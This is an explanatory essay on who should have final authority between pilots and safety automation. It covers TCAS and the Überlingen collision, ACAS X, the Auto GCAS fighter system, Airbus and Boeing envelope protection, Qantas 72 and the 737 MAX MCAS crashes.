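| 33 | Waited for a reply | Began to descend | The copilot pointed out the "climb"; the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down |
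| 29 | Repeated the instruction to descend | Descended | Acknowledged, then descended faster |
| 22 | Soon turned back to the Airbus | TCAS announced "increase descent"; the captain complied | Kept descending |
| 13 | Did not hear the Boeing's report | Reported a "TCAS descent" | Kept descending |
| 8 | Was dealing with the Airbus | Kept descending | TCAS announced "increase climb"; the crew kept descending |
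| 0 | | Collided at 34,890 feet | Collided at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board died. The earlier example uses the distance and closing speed of these two aircraft when TCAS issued instructions for one to climb and the other to descend, 36 seconds before they collided.

TCAS had advised the Boeing to descend because the Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing would have passed roughly 700 feet below it, even at the first rate of descent TCAS advised. Doing the opposite of what TCAS advised was therefore much more dangerous than ignoring it.

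The Tupolev crew had reasons to keep descending when TCAS announced "climb". They had already started to descend, and the controller had mentioned the other aircraft, so they could assume that the controller had seen the problem and solved it. The BFU thinks they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. They had also seen the Boeing's lights, but nobody can reliably judge another aircraft's altitude in the dark at that distance. The navigator expected the Boeing to pass beneath them.

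The controller did not know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS. The radar picture in Zurich refreshed only every 12 seconds, and it first showed the Boeing's descent 8 seconds before the collision. The controller also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was ahead to the right, when it was ahead to the left.

The BFU found that the immediate causes were the controller's late instruction and the Tupolev crew's descent against TCAS instructions. It also attributed the collision to the air traffic company's management and to contradictory regulations, and judged that the controller could not safely do all the assigned tasks. In 2004 a man whose wife and two children had died in the Tupolev killed the controller. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of the company's employees of negligent homicide. After the Uber crash in Tempe, by contrast, prosecutors charged only the backup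 driver.

### Rules that pointed both ways

In 2002 a pilot could read the rules as favouring either TCAS or the controller. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS instruction, but it put the warning in a volume of mainly technical specifications. Its procedures for pilots let them use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a traffic conflict, and did not cover cases where a controller and TCAS gave opposite instructions.

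The Tupolev's flight manual was no clearer. It described following the controller's instructions as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional instrument. One table listed the climb instruction as a recommendation, but elsewhere the manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could easily take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority.

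Some European guidance told pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller, but this guidance did not bind the operator of either aircraft. The Tupolev crew was not the only one to follow the controller instead. Eurocontrol's *Follow the RA!* (2002), a bulletin from the month of the collision, describes a Boeing 737 crew that kept following the controller's instruction to descend after TCAS told them to climb.

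In October 2002 the BFU recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS instructions, whatever the controller said before, during or after them. It accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but argued that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

ICAO rewrote its procedures accordingly. UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* contains the European rule, which Britain has kept. ACAS, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System, is the standard that TCAS implements. Pilots must follow a TCAS instruction immediately, even if the controller has told them to do something else, unless obeying TCAS would endanger the aircraft. They must also never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, and the rule states no exception to this. A pilot who thinks TCAS is wrong to order a climb may therefore sometimes decline to climb, but may not descend instead.

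Once a pilot reports an instruction from TCAS, the rule also forbids the controller to try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from any others the manoeuvre affects, until the aircraft has returned to its cleared path or the crew has acknowledged a new clearance. This largely avoids giving the controller a duty without the authority to carry it out.

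The pilot is in a more awkward position, responsible for the outcome but with little freedom in how to respond. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.3201 General*, the pilot in command remains responsible for taking the action that will best avert a collision. US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation adds that a crew that does not respond to TCAS "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

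TCAS instructions take precedence over the controller's only briefly. Eurocontrol's *ACAS II Bulletin 19* reminds pilots that they must follow the controller's clearances unless TCAS has issued an instruction to climb or descend. Pilots must not use the TCAS traffic display to plan their own turns or changes of altitude, because the controller may be arranging the traffic in a way they cannot see.

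### Why pilots should trust TCAS, and when it fails

The main reason to obey TCAS is that it has better information for this one task. It recalculates the time to closest approach every second. FlightGlobal reported that a controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately. TCAS also coordinates with the other aircraft, so when one crew receives an instruction to climb, the other usually receives one to descend. The controller may not know about either instruction until a pilot has time to report it.

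Seeing the other aircraft is a weaker reason to disobey TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, than it seems, because the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft. *ACAS II*, a bulletin from the European aviation safety regulator EASA, warned that crews could read some manuals as allowing them to disregard TCAS based on what they saw.

Even pilots who always obey TCAS can collide, because it cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. Both aircraft had TCAS, but the Embraer's transponder had stopped working and its crew had not noticed.

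The software also worked badly when a pilot disobeyed an instruction. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse its instructions, telling the Boeing to climb once the Tupolev was clearly descending, but only if the Boeing was already more than 100 feet above the Tupolev. The two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude as they descended, so TCAS never reversed. The designers had set strict conditions because frequent reversals would have made pilots distrust TCAS. Version 7.1, compulsory for most larger aircraft in Europe since December 2015, is better at detecting that two aircraft are climbing or descending together.

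That version also replaced the TCAS announcement "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". The old wording meant that pilots should climb or descend more slowly, but some misunderstood it and did so faster.

TCAS also gives many instructions that pilots might consider unnecessary. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, from the aviation safety library SKYbrary, reports that in about two thirds of European cases the aircraft did not significantly breach the distance that controllers must keep between them. Some of these instructions may still have been justified, since the aircraft may have been heading for a collision when TCAS acted. But the high proportion helps explain why a pilot might doubt the next instruction.

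Some pilots still followed the controller instead of TCAS after the Überlingen collision. Learmount, writing for FlightGlobal, described a Boeing 767 crew that climbed on a controller's instruction when TCAS had told them to descend. An Airbus A319 crew was also climbing, as its own TCAS had instructed. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally. Even when a rule establishes who has final authority, pilots have to remember it in the few seconds they have to respond.

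### Autopilots that fly the manoeuvre

On some Airbus aircraft, if the autopilot is on when TCAS issues an instruction, it flies the climb or descent itself. The pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot to fly manually. If the autopilot is off, the cockpit display guides the pilot through the manoeuvre. Eurocontrol's *Network Manager Operational Safety Study*, which examined why pilots had not followed TCAS, discusses this feature in a chapter on industry best practice.

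Automatic flying makes a prompt response more likely and reduces the risk that a startled pilot will pull too hard or push the wrong way. It does not improve the instruction, and a pilot who disconnects the autopilot still has the same duty to follow TCAS.

Airbus has another function designed to prevent the conflict from arising. When an aircraft climbs quickly towards its assigned altitude, TCAS can predict that it will continue into the aircraft above. The function makes the autopilot slow the climb or descent earlier, so that TCAS is less likely to intervene.

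### ACAS X

TCAS chooses instructions by following rules that engineers wrote by hand. For its successor, a family of systems called ACAS X, engineers instead specify probabilities for how aircraft will move from one second to the next and how quickly pilots will respond. They also assign each undesirable event a penalty, which is very large for a collision and much smaller for an alarm or a change of instruction.

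A computer then works backwards from the closest approach. For a vast number of combinations of altitude difference, vertical speed and time remaining, it calculates the expected penalty for telling the pilot to climb, descend or do nothing. The aircraft carries the results in a table. In flight, ACAS X estimates the situation every second, allows for uncertainty in its measurements, and selects the instruction with the lowest expected penalty.

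This improves on the similar break-even calculation for emergency braking, which treats the choice as now or never. ACAS X can also account for the value of waiting a second, because the other aircraft may turn away and the system can still issue an instruction if it does not. As the aircraft near their closest approach, waiting becomes less valuable, so a lower probability of collision is enough to justify an alarm. People still have to decide how heavily to penalize each outcome. If they penalize unnecessary alarms too lightly, the system will alarm too often even if the computer does the arithmetic correctly.

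ICAO's standards have covered ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, since November 2022. Eurocontrol reports that Europe approved it in March 2025, together with ACAS Xo. ACAS Xo adds modes for special operations such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways. ACAS Xa alerts pilots if their transponder unexpectedly goes into standby, the kind of failure that made the Embraer invisible over Brazil. ACAS Xu, for uncrewed aircraft, can avoid collisions by turning as well as by climbing or descending.

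Another version, ACAS Xr, is for helicopters. It drew attention after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. The aircraft were at about 300 feet, too low for TCAS to give instructions to climb or descend. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* describes a simulation at MIT of several ways to avoid that collision, in which only ACAS Xr succeeded consistently. The simulation is good evidence that TCAS has a gap at low altitude, but it reproduced only one accident, so it is much weaker evidence of how often ACAS Xr would raise needless alarms around a busy airport.

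### A fighter that pulls itself up

Auto GCAS prevents a pilot from flying a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes usually happen because the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that they account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the system together.

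A computer on the aircraft continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began an emergency recovery at that moment. It compares this path with a digital map of the terrain, using satellite navigation to locate the aircraft. As long as the recovery would clear the ground by a safety margin, the system does nothing. When the margin is about to disappear, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the system returns control to the pilot.

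Suppose a fighter is diving towards flat ground at an angle of 30° and a speed of 250 metres a second (about 490 knots). It loses 125 metres of height every second. In a 5 g pull-up, about 1 g goes into counteracting gravity, which leaves about 4 g to curve the path. The radius of the curve is therefore

*v*² / 4*g* = 250² / (4 × 9.8) ≈ 1,600 metres

The aircraft loses 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 210 metres, of altitude before it is level. If it first spends a second rolling upright, it loses another 125. Auto GCAS must then act at about 335 metres above the ground, plus its safety margin. Without the margin, that is 2.7 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground.

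An unconscious pilot would not react at all, and a pilot who first noticed the danger at that height would react too late. Even if the pilot reacted in 1.35 seconds, as the pilots in the 1947 experiment did, the fighter would lose another 170 metres in that time.

### Why saving the pilot comes last

The designers gave Auto GCAS, a system for preventing collisions, three priorities in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions.

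Putting "do no harm" first means that the system must not create a new danger, for instance by pulling up violently when nothing is wrong. If it cannot confirm that its data are reliable, it should not intervene, even though it may then miss a real emergency. The second priority exists because fighter pilots fly low and dive at the ground on purpose. A system that interrupted an attack or a low pass through a valley would make the aircraft less effective, and pilots would switch it off.

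More people can easily die because pilots switch a collision avoidance system off than because it activates late. If a sensitive system could prevent 98% of collisions but pilots switched it off on half of their flights, it would prevent only 49%. A less sensitive system that could prevent 90% would save far more pilots if they always left it on.

The engineers therefore looked for a trigger point that attentive pilots would almost never reach. Test pilots flew low passes and steep dives to find how late a pilot would willingly pull up, and the engineers set the system to act even later. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move together as the trigger point approaches, so a pilot who is watching can pull up first. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that one test programme made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, ending with flights over Death Valley and the canyons of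 the Sierra Nevada.

Auto GCAS can wait until a crash is almost certain and lose little of its benefit, provided that its map and its prediction of the aircraft's path are accurate. A fighter that pulls up at the last safe moment avoids the ground just as well as one that pulls up five seconds earlier. Waiting is less reasonable for a car, because each fraction of a second it delays braking may add to the speed of the crash.

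TCAS cannot wait like this, because an airliner with unbelted passengers cannot safely pull 5 g and a pilot needs several seconds to respond. It has to act on a prediction about half a minute ahead, when either aircraft may still change course. Some of its unnecessary instructions result from acting early enough to allow a gentle manoeuvre.

### The record of Auto GCAS

In May 2016 a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness in an F-16 during a training manoeuvre. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of its dive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, calls it the fourth confirmed save. The cockpit display recorded it on video. The incident is a strong case for automatic action because nobody was able to make a decision.

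The official count has grown slowly since then. The Air Force Research Laboratory earlier credited the system with saving 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, most recently in July 2020. The laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, which is later but undated, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The system reached the F-35 in 2019 and is planned for more than 3,200 of those aircraft.

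The Air Force Research Laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which an F-16 flies into terrain. That figure describes what the system should be able to do, and the number of saves alone cannot confirm it. Calculating the actual rate would also require the number of crashes that happened with the system installed, which the laboratory does not give with its count of saves. Nor does it give the number of needless pull-ups there, which one would need to judge the harm from false activations.

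Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2016 that the test squadron was still testing fixes for problems that had appeared in service, but it did not describe the problems. The design also has limits. The map covers terrain but not other aircraft, a navigation error can misplace the fighter on the map, and an aircraft that is out of control or too slow may be unable to pull up however early the system acts. Older F-16s needed a new flight computer to run this kind of software.

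### Who may refuse

A pilot can override Auto GCAS during a recovery with a switch on the control stick. Some airliners' flight controls, by contrast, have built-in limits that a pilot may have no simple way to cancel. During an Auto GCAS recovery, the pilot has very little time to object, but the maneuver lasts several seconds, so a conscious pilot who knows that the map is wrong can still stop it.

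On Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, Auto GCAS is at level 7 or above because it acts without asking, while TCAS without an autopilot link is at level 4 because it only recommends an action. Yet a fighter pilot can cancel Auto GCAS's action, while an airline pilot is legally required to follow TCAS's recommendation. The scale cannot show this difference because TCAS gets its authority from a regulation.

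Auto GCAS moves the controls itself because time is short, but TCAS outranks the controller because two crews that have to act together without speaking to each other need to follow the same source. TCAS leaves enough time for a trained pilot to respond, and at Überlingen the Tupolev's crew had enough time to discuss what to do. But they had no way to know that the Boeing's pilots were receiving the opposite instruction. Whether the shared source is a person or a machine matters less, though TCAS is the better choice because it has fresher data and sends its instructions to both aircraft.

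Overriding Auto GCAS in a fighter is easier to defend than overriding a system that keeps two airliners apart. No other pilot is relying on the fighter to follow a plan, and the risk falls mainly on the people in that aircraft, though people on the ground may also die.

Weber describes a newer system for fighters, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System, which steers them away from each other, and a combined system that protects against both the ground and other aircraft. Here too, a pilot who overrides an automatic turn away from another fighter may put the other crew in danger.

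## Flight controls that limit or overrule the pilot

Auto GCAS takes over a fighter for a few seconds when a crash is almost certain, whereas many airliners limit what their pilots can do for the whole flight. If the pilot of an Airbus A320 pulls the control stick all the way back and holds it there, the aircraft will normally not stall, because computers raise the nose only as far as they calculate is safe.

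Flight envelope protection limits or overrules the pilot's commands to keep an aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, bank angles, loads and angles of attack at which it can fly safely. Software can enforce these limits most completely in a fly-by-wire aircraft, where the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail.

### What the computers limit

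The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift up to a critical angle, around 15° for many wings. Beyond that, the air no longer follows the top of the wing and lift falls, which is called a stall.

The load factor is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight, and pilots express it in g. An airliner must withstand 2.5 g without lasting damage and 3.75 g, one and a half times as much, without breaking.

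The limits depend on each other. In a level turn at a bank angle φ, only part of the lift points upwards, so the load factor is

*n* = 1 / cos φ

In a level turn, the load factor is 2 g at a bank of 60° and about 2.5 g at 66°. The speed at which the wing stalls rises with the square root of the load factor, so at 2.5 g it is 58% higher than in level flight. A pilot who banks steeply to avoid something can therefore stall at a speed that was safe in level flight.

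### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing both protect the flight envelope in their fly-by-wire airliners, but they disagree about who should have final authority at its edge. Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed while the system is working normally. Boeing uses soft limits, which the pilot can exceed by overcoming added resistance in the controls.

| | Airbus, in normal operation | Boeing 777 and 787 |
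|---|---|---|
| Bank angle | The roll stops at 67° | Beyond about 35° the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can keep rolling |
| Angle of attack | A full pull gives the highest safe angle and no more | The control column gets heavier, but the pilot can still pull into a stall |
| Load factor | 2.5 g at most | The pilot can exceed 2.5 g |
| Excessive speed | The computers raise the nose, even against the stick | The column gets heavier as the pilot pushes |

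Airbus argues that a hard limit lets the pilot use the aircraft's full performance without having to judge where the safe range ends. Boeing argues that designers cannot foresee every emergency, and that a pilot may need to risk damaging the aircraft to avoid hitting the ground.

Both sides have a point. Suppose an airliner is diving at 30° and 200 metres a second (about 390 knots). Using the same calculation as for the fighter, a pilot who pulls out at 2.5 g loses about 365 metres of height. Pulling 3.75 g would reduce the loss to about 200 metres, which could save everyone on board. But a pilot who feared breaking the aircraft and pulled only 1.8 g would lose about 680 metres. A hard limit of 2.5 g prevents the 3.75 g recovery, but it makes it easier for a frightened pilot to pull the full 2.5 g.

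Boeing's argument has a precedent. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost control over the Pacific after an engine lost power. The aircraft fell about 30,000 feet. The recovery put a load of about 5 g on it and damaged the tail, but it landed safely. Supporters of hard limits can reply that a limit on bank angle would probably have prevented the fall.

The argument for a pilot's override is much weaker for the angle-of-attack limit. An airliner can withstand somewhat more than 2.5 g, but a wing pulled beyond its critical angle produces less lift, so a pilot near the ground gains nothing by stalling. If the computers have the correct angle, it is hard to think of a good reason to exceed the limit.

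### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board when its flight computers acted on incorrect angle-of-attack data and suddenly pitched the aircraft down. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigated for three years, and its *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the fault from a data unit to the elevators on the tail.

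The A330 has three air data units, which convert readings from external sensors into speed, altitude and angle of attack. One unit began to mislabel its measurements, so the flight computers could receive an altitude, for example, labeled as an angle of attack. The unit sent the resulting false spikes as valid data.

The flight computers compared the angles from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed greatly from the others, the computers ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This dealt with almost any single spike. But if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value stopped being used, the computers could treat it as valid data.

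Two minutes after the unit failed, the computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, to push the nose down. The captain pulled back on the stick, at first without effect. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The aircraft lost 650 feet. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again, less severely, and the crew diverted to Learmonth.

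At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. At least 60 seated passengers had their seat belts unfastened, and they and the people standing suffered the most and the worst injuries.

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for dealing with the faulty unit, then redesigned how the computers process angle of attack. The manufacturer of the data unit agreed to improve the unit's self-tests. Nobody found out what had triggered the fault. Investigators thought a software bug or radio interference unlikely, and had too little evidence to tell whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip.

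The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, and judged the flaw to be within the risk that certification rules allowed. Those rules generally allow a failure of this severity up to once in 10 million hours. But one event is weak evidence of such a low rate, because by the usual 95% standard it is also compatible with a true rate of one in 5 million hours, twice the limit.

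Comparing three sensors does not always help either. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in the same position as the aircraft climbed away from Bilbao, so the computers used their readings and rejected the correct one. The aircraft dropped about 4,000 feet before the crew could level it by holding the stick back. They later switched off one of the air data units, which made the computers remove the hard limits. An Airbus pilot who cannot override a limit may therefore still be able to deactivate it, but only if they know which switch to use and have time to find it.

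### What MCAS was for

The Boeing 737 MAX's control column works the elevators through cables and hydraulics, and no computer stops the pilot from stalling the aircraft, so it is not a fly-by-wire airliner in this sense. Yet a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts in two crashes that killed 346 people.

According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), Boeing added MCAS because the 737 MAX's engines made the control column lighter to pull than regulations allow in tight turns and near a stall. The engines are larger than those on the previous 737 and mounted higher and further forward. MCAS made the column feel heavier by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail that carries the elevators. It operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

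Boeing first allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer by up to 0.6° at a time. In 2016, after deciding that the aircraft also needed help at low speeds, Boeing raised the maximum at those speeds to 2.5°. The motor turned the stabilizer at 0.27° a second, so a full 2.5° movement took just over nine seconds.

MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor wrongly showed a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down in level flight.

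Pilots had several ways to resist MCAS, the automatic system that could push the 737 MAX's nose down, but each had a weakness. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the stabilizer from moving to push the nose down. MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this feature whenever MCAS was active. This removed the override that a startled pilot would use instinctively.

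The pilot could still stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but each use also reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

To stop MCAS from moving the stabilizer, the crew had to cut power to the stabilizer motor with two switches between the seats. This also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so they then had to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand.

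### Why pilots had not been told

The manual and training given to the pilots of the first aircraft to crash did not mention MCAS. Shneiderman attributes the omission to the designers' belief that the system could not fail. Boeing's safety work does not support that explanation, because the company's engineers and test pilots considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. They assumed a pilot would notice within three seconds and correct it.

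Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep the MAX similar to its predecessor, because airlines wanted to move their existing pilots to it without simulator training. In a settlement with US prosecutors in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about MCAS. As a result, a key FAA document on training left out MCAS, as did the manuals and training material for US airlines. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud in 2022.

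The assumption about pilots also weakened the engineering. Because Boeing expected pilots to correct a false activation quickly, it rated one as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". That rating did not require the detailed fault analyses that would probably have drawn attention to the reliance on a single sensor. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer without simulating a failed sensor, so the test pilots did not face the alarms it would have set off. Boeing's pilots also discussed repeated activations and decided that they were no worse than one, since the crew would correct each.

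AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that an international panel criticised the FAA for delegating too much of the certification to Boeing. The panel found that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete function.

### Lion Air Flight 610

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Bali replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX with one that read 21° too high. On the flight to Jakarta that evening, MCAS pushed the nose down several times, and a third pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. The captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the stabilizer motor, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Afterwards the captain reported some of the faults, but not the diving or the use of the switches.

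The next morning another crew took off in the same aircraft. The captain's column shook for most of the flight, falsely warning of a stall, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer searched the handbook for the checklist on unreliable airspeed while air traffic control kept calling with new headings.

After the crew raised the flaps for the last time, MCAS activated 21 times in just over five minutes. The captain countered it each time with the trim switches, then asked the first officer to take over. In the flight recorder data for what followed, lower trim figures mean that the stabilizer is pushing the nose further down, and zero is the limit.

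| Seconds before the recording ended | What happened | Trim afterwards | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | MCAS activated for 8 seconds | 3.4, from 5.4 | |
| 46 | First officer trimmed up for 1 second | 3.5 | |
| 39 | MCAS activated for about 3 seconds | 2.9 | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 35 | First officer trimmed up for 4 seconds | 3.4 | |
| 27 | MCAS activated for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb (37 kg) |
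| 18 | First officer trimmed up for 2 seconds | 1.3 | |
| 11 | MCAS activated for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb (42 kg) |
| 8 | First officer trimmed up for 2 seconds; the aircraft was falling at over 10,000 feet a minute | | |
| 1 | MCAS activated again | | |

Certification rules allow an aircraft to require a two-handed pull of at most 75 lb for a short time. By the end, the first officer was pulling harder than that, but the aircraft still dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

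Boeing's three-second assumption had proved wrong early in the flight. When MCAS first activated, the captain pulled the column back within two seconds but did not use the trim switches until MCAS had run for ten seconds. The captain was reacting to a heavy column and had no reason to suspect a function that the manual did not mention.

Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors and that Boeing's design alone would not have caused the crash. A proper check of the new sensor, or a fuller report from the previous crew, could have kept the aircraft on the ground. Boeing had intended a message to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but a software mistake made it work only on aircraft with an optional gauge. About 20% of airlines had chosen the gauge, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided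 it did not affect safety and planned to fix it in 2020.

### Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure that relied on the cutout switches. The agency had concluded from the flight to Jakarta that an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the problem. That single flight was weak evidence, because the crew had a third pilot to help.

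On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX failed just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS pushed the nose down twice, and the crew then used the cutout switches as the procedure required. But the engines were still at takeoff power, and the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail prevented the pilots from turning the trim wheel by hand. More than two minutes later, someone apparently restored power to the motor, because the electric trim briefly worked again. MCAS then activated once more, and the aircraft crashed less than half a minute later, killing all 157 people on board.

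The FAA later had Boeing test the force needed to turn the wheel, and the aircraft met the requirements up to its maximum operating speed, which the Ethiopian aircraft had exceeded. Slowing down sooner would have made the wheel easier to turn, and the revised checklist includes this information.

Investigators disagreed about this crash. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's official *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives the probable cause as repeated nose-down commands from MCAS because of false sensor data, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The US NTSB objected that the bureau had left out evidence that the sensor lost its vane after hitting something, most likely a bird. It also said the finding that crews lacked documentation was misleading, because Boeing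 had sent every operator information about MCAS four months before the crash.

The disagreement matters to the airline and the manufacturer, but less for the design. Birds hit aircraft regularly, and an airliner should not repeatedly push its nose down because a bird has broken a vane.

### The redesign

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA approved its return in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software, wiring, checklists and training. Three changes to MCAS affect whether the pilot or the software has final authority.

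| Change | What happens now | Effect on final authority |
|---|---|---|
| Two sensors compared | If they differ by more than 5.5° for a set time, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight | The machine stops competing with the pilot when its information is doubtful |
| One activation per event | MCAS can act again only after the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold | A pilot who overrides it no longer sets off another round |
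| A limit on total movement | MCAS stops before the stabilizer can overpower the elevators | The pilot can always keep the aircraft level by pulling on the column |

With only two sensors, the computers can detect that one is wrong but not which one. Switching MCAS off is reasonable because the aircraft is still controllable without it, but switching off would be much worse for a function that the pilot needed to stay in the air. However, if the electronics detect that a sensor's circuit has failed, MCAS keeps operating with the other sensor alone. The FAA accepted this because a second failure on the same flight is extremely improbable, and even then MCAS could make only one movement of up to 2.5°.

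Under the rule of one activation per event, the pilot can interrupt MCAS with the trim switches but cannot cancel it completely. It may resume if the angle of attack is still high and rising when the pilot releases the switches, but its movements during the whole event cannot add up to more than one full activation. This is a sensible compromise, since a pilot who touches the trim in a real approach to a stall may still need MCAS to make the column heavier.

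The limit on total movement does the most to restore the pilot's authority. Before the redesign, a pilot had to recognise the problem, remember the right switches and use them in time. Now pulling back on the control column, which both crews did anyway, is enough to overcome the system. Under a new FAA requirement, safe flight after a failure must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

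### Whether these failures condemn machine authority

A critic could argue that no machine should be able to overrule a pilot, because in both cases a computer acted on false data and the pilots could not stop it.

The 737 MAX is poor support for that view, because its pilots formally had final authority. They could override MCAS with the trim switches and deactivate it with the cutout switches. At least on paper, the design would have satisfied a rule that users must always be able to override the system, such as the one Jalaeian and colleagues propose. But the pilots lacked the knowledge, time and physical strength to use that authority. Boeing had relied on them as the safeguard against MCAS without telling them about it.

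Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* points out how little in MCAS had to change to make a false activation harmless. Boeing could keep automatic trim, but it had to make MCAS check its data and limit how far the function could adjust the trim.

Qantas Flight 72 is the better example for the critic, because a hard limit did overrule the pilot. A soft limit might have let the captain shorten the dive, though probably not by much, as the command lasted less than two seconds and a surprised pilot needs most of that time to react. Still, the case shows that a hard limit is only as reliable as the data behind it. If the false data had persisted close to the ground, an override could have prevented a crash.

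In other crashes, pilots lost control and no computer stopped them. Three Boeing 737s, flown by Flash Airlines in 2004 and by Adam Air and Kenya Airways in 2007, rolled to 100° or more because disoriented or distracted pilots did not correct the bank. The crashes killed 364 people. A working bank limit of 67° would very probably have prevented rolls like these.

Soft limits, which pilots can override, have failed too. In February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop slowed down too much on its approach to Buffalo, New York. A device called a stick pusher correctly moved the control column forward to prevent a stall, but the captain pulled back against it. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 50 people.

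Hard limits can also disappear just when they are needed. Four months after the Colgan crash, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. Without reliable speed readings, the computers turned off the protection against stalling and handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. It was right to remove the protection when the data were unreliable, but pilots who spend their careers flying with a hard limit get little practice at flying without one.

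### What accident data can and cannot show

Airbus's published accident rates show far fewer fatal losses of control per flight in the generation of airliners with envelope protection than in the one before it. But newer aircraft also have better displays, and their pilots have had better training in recovering from upsets, so some of the improvement would have happened without the limits.

The comparison doesn't show whether hard limits are better than soft ones, because Airbus groups the Boeing 777 and 787 with its own aircraft in the protected generation. It also places the 737 MAX in the older generation, so two crashes caused largely by automation make aircraft without envelope protection look worse.

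Fatal losses of control are now so rare that comparing two designs directly would take decades. Suppose one design has a fatal loss of control every 20 million flights and another is twice as safe. After 40 million flights of each, we would expect two crashes of the first and one of the second. By chance, the safer design would still have at least as many crashes as the other about 39% of the time.

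Accident records also leave out most successes. When a hard limit stops a pilot from stalling, the aircraft usually lands normally and nobody outside the airline hears of it. One exception is the US Airways Airbus A320 that landed on the Hudson River in January 2009 after geese disabled both engines. All 155 people on board survived. In the last seconds, the captain could pull the stick fully back without risking a stall because the flight control software would prevent one. The software also softened his commands, which may have made the aircraft hit the water a little harder.

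## Automatic shutdown of nuclear reactors and the Three Mile Island accident

Flight envelope protection limits a pilot throughout the flight, whereas a nuclear reactor's protection system does not intervene on most days. Once it does, though, the reactor's operators have less say than a pilot.

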